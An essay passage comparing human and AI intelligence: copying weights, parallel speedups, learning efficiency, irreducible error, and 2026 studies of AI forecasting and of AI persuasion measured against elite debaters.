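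People have to put what they know into words, which is much slower than copying a model's weights. GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits when stored at 16 bits each. If a spoken sentence carries 100 bits and takes three seconds, saying that many bits would take about 2,700 years. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the other copies already have much of what the weights contain. Companies also usually freeze a model's weights before they release it, so a chatbot that learns something from one user does not pass it on to the copies talking to other users unless the company later trains on the conversation or gives the copies shared notes.

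Having many copies also helps less with some kinds of work than with others. If a fraction *p* of a project can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in order, the project gets done faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of a task can be divided among copies of an AI, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. Ten thousand copies finish it only about ten times as fast as one, because the remaining 10% still takes the same amount of time.

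Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The error of the average forecast then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/*n*, which is 0.55 for ten forecasters and about 0.50 for ten thousand. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of the two best AI forecasters did better than the best one alone, and teams of up to ten did about equally well, but larger teams did worse. The larger teams included weaker members, and many of the forecasters were built on similar OpenAI models.

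Human institutions are also collective intelligences. A company of 10,000 people can outperform any one of them, but no one concludes that its employees have become smarter. If a model runs as 10,000 copies, it is fair to compare the whole group with an organisation and a single copy with a person.

### How human limits shape human intelligence

People's limited speed and inability to copy their minds may help explain why they think as they do. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that human minds have to solve problems under limits of time, computation and communication. People live for only a few decades, so they have to learn quickly from few examples. Each person has only one brain, so they break large problems into smaller ones. Since nobody can copy the contents of a brain, each generation has to teach the next, which allows knowledge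 to accumulate as culture.

If Griffiths is right, much of what we admire in human intelligence is an adaptation to limits that constrain AI much less. A system that can read for the equivalent of many lifetimes has less need to learn from a few examples, and a system that can copy its weights has less need to teach. We should then expect AI to be capable without being intelligent in quite the way we are. But a skill that arose because of a limit can be just as useful as any other. Learning from a few examples still matters to a doctor who faces a new disease, because she has only a handful of cases to learn from, however fast her computer is.

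### A child and a language model

People seem most clearly ahead in learning efficiency. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) puts the number of words a child has heard by age 13 at less than 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 110,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

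The comparison is not entirely fair to the model. A child also sees, touches things and gets answers to questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model learns many languages and far more facts than any teenager knows. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Children born blind, for example, still learn to speak fluently.

Many people take this as evidence that language models are less intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi says the easiest explanation for the enormous disparity is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model learns through the sheer amount of data. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it, the gap would count directly against the training process.

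Chen and his co-authors, who think AI already has general intelligence, reply that someone who took ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who reached the same level in one. They are right about chess, and slow training likewise doesn't make a finished model's answers any worse. But the example leaves out what happens when the two masters take up a new game. If they learn it at their old rates, the faster one will master it in a year and the slower one in ten. Their learning speed therefore affects how well they will cope with new tasks.

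A machine that needs a lot of practice to learn can sometimes make up for it by practising faster. AlphaZero could play an enormous number of chess games in a few hours because a computer can simulate chess. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts this with self-driving cars. They also improved by practising and collecting data, but this took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe. Needing a lot of practice is therefore a greater disadvantage where each attempt takes months or could hurt someone, as in drug trials and economic policy.

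A model that took trillions of words to train can still learn quickly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that language models can learn a limited set of tasks from a few examples in their input. Since they wrote that, GPT-6 Astra has learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people needed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training is inefficient, but not that AI generally learns more slowly than people.

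### How much room there is above us

A much better mind would gain little at a task people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the same is true of some much more important tasks, because they have a high "irreducible error", the error that nobody can avoid when events are partly random.

Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone could know. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of:

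0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no further information could make it more predictable. The best forecast is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) of 0.21. A less well-informed forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 gets 0.25. The less well-informed forecaster therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing, and even a superintelligence could improve on that score by only 0.01.

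On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially those working in teams or using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that the predictions need careful wording, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

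### Forecasting in 2026

The test that best fits the forecasting prediction took place in the first months of 2026, when Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the AI systems could not see their forecasts. For a question whose answer turned out to be yes, the AI team's score was:

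100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

The AI team averaged −1.25, the score it would get if the professionals had given an event that happened an 80% chance and the AI team had given it 79%. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was about −20, which corresponds to 80% for the professionals and 65% for the AI team.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that during the summer, Metaculus forecasters put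 the chance of an AI winning the cup at only 15%.

The win doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor stress teams in their prediction. The questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, to oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak, and all resolved within about four months. A single tournament also involves a good deal of luck. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from August, found that Metaculus' professional team had beaten the AI team in every comparison up to then.

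In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also suggested a draw between AI and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so AI has had two more years to improve. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is reasonable. Forecasts that depend on a condition, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, seem harder for AI. The experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at these than the best people.

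So the prediction has held so far, but AI matching people is weak evidence that people are near the limit. An AI's performance when it reaches the human level doesn't show whether it will stop there or keep improving. Alexander suggests waiting to see which happens, and expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

### Persuasion in 2026

The evidence on persuasion is more striking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI models and human experts argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and weren't told whether they had talked to a person. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid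 to research them. In a further round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested AI models that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
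| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

AI clearly beat the debaters, but its lead over the coached ones disappeared when it had to write short messages slowly. This is the test for quality described above, except that the researchers slowed the AI down instead of giving people more time. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of information rather than better arguments. The restricted AI also exchanged more messages than the coached debaters, so it may have been slightly less persuasive per word.

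In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable.

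None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and they often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection in 2025 to an earlier study, in which participants could forfeit a £20 bonus. A proper test would need people to do something clearly bad for them. For ethical reasons, researchers can hardly arrange that on a realistic scale.

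But the results count against the reason for the prediction, which was that human persuaders are already close to the limit. In typed conversation, at least, it was possible to be more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world. It is uncertain how far this applies in other settings. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of the normal speed of speech, so they might do better face to face. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might be harder to beat.

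Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks need fast reactions or long calculations. Their own two examples, persuasion and forecasting, now look like exceptions. AI lost its lead in persuasion when it had to write at human speed, and speed seems to matter in forecasting too. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen considers AI's judgement generally worse than ours. He thinks its enormous advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If so, people fell well short of what careful research could achieve because they didn't have time to do enough of it.
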